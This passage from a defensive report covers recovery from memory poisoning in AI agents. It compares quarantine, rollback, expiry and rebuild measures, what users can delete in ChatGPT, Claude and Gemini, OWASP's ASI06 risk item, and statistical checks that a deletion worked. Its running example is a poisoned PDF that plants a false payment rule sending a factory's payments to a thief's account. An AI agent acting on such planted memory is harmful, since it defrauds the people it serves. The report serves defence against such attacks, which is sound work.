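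Quarantine keeps an entry but prevents the agent from retrieving it until someone has reviewed it. In Munirathinam's format, searches don't return writes marked for approval until a reviewer accepts them. Lin and colleagues describe a design from the memory company Zep that withdraws an already stored skill from search if somebody deletes a record it depends on. Legitimate entries are unavailable during the review but are not permanently lost.

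A full rebuild starts again from sources the operator trusts. It requires the original documents and conversations, with reliable labels to exclude the PDF, and it loses anything whose source no longer exists. A partial rebuild can be much smaller. In the best case that *Selective Revocation and Replay* describes, a travel agent recovered after the harness revoked four stored items and repeated two writes.

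| Measure | What the harness must have kept | Honest memory lost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only log | Every write, with its time and source | None, but the log removes nothing | Recommended as a basis for repair |
| Versioned entries or files | Earlier versions | Later good changes to the restored item | Available in products |
| Snapshot rollback | A complete copy from before the attack | Everything learned since | Tested by Su and colleagues |
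| Expiry | Dates or records of use | Old or rarely used facts | Proposed, without a test against poisoning |
| Quarantine after discovery | Sources or derivation records | None permanently | Described as a design |
| Deleting descendants and rebuilding them | A complete derivation record and the surviving sources | Little after rebuilding | Tested by Ameur and colleagues |
| Full rebuild | All trusted originals, with labels | Anything without a surviving trusted source | Recommended, with tests only of partial rebuilds |

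For most poisoned files, deleting the descendants and rebuilding them looks like the best choice, provided the records exist. Restoring a snapshot is a sensible fallback if the factory notices the fraud within days, but every further week of delay means losing another week of useful work.

### What users can inspect and delete

Ordinary users have fewer options. Claude and Gemini let them edit saved memories, but ChatGPT's memory summary may be incomplete, so a clerk who finds no account number there can't conclude that the assistant no longer stores it.

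After finding the false rule, the clerk would need to delete the memory, the uploaded PDF (which ChatGPT keeps separately from the chat) and any skill that uses the rule. The clerk should also delete the old conversation if the assistant can search past chats. Because the payment skill looks like an ordinary procedure, a list of memories helps only if it shows where each entry came from.

Su and colleagues describe some further controls for developers. Google's Agent Development Kit can rewind a session, but this does not restore data shared across a user's sessions or reverse changes in outside systems. OpenAI's software kit for agents can remove recent items from a conversation's history. Neither control would undo a rule that had already spread through long-term memory.

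OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, lists "Memory and Context Poisoning" as item ASI06 among the ten main risks for agentic applications in 2026. According to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*, the item covers stored context, embeddings and RAG stores. A company that cleaned only the visible list of memories would address just part of the risk. Lin and colleagues cite OWASP Agent Memory Guard, open-source software released in August 2026, as an industry reference for integrity checks, snapshots and rollback.

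### Checking that a repair worked

Lin and colleagues recommend testing a deletion by its effects. The tester decides in advance which questions to ask and what risk ε to accept, then checks that

Pr(the answer exposes the deleted content) ≤ ε

The same questions should produce the poisoned content before the deletion. Otherwise, clean answers afterward aren't evidence that the deletion worked. The factory could ask the assistant in new sessions how to pay the pump supplier, using varied wording. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one question in twenty still produces the thief's account, it would need 59 clean answers in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Even then, the result would apply only to similar questions, and the test could miss an entry that takes effect only on a certain date.
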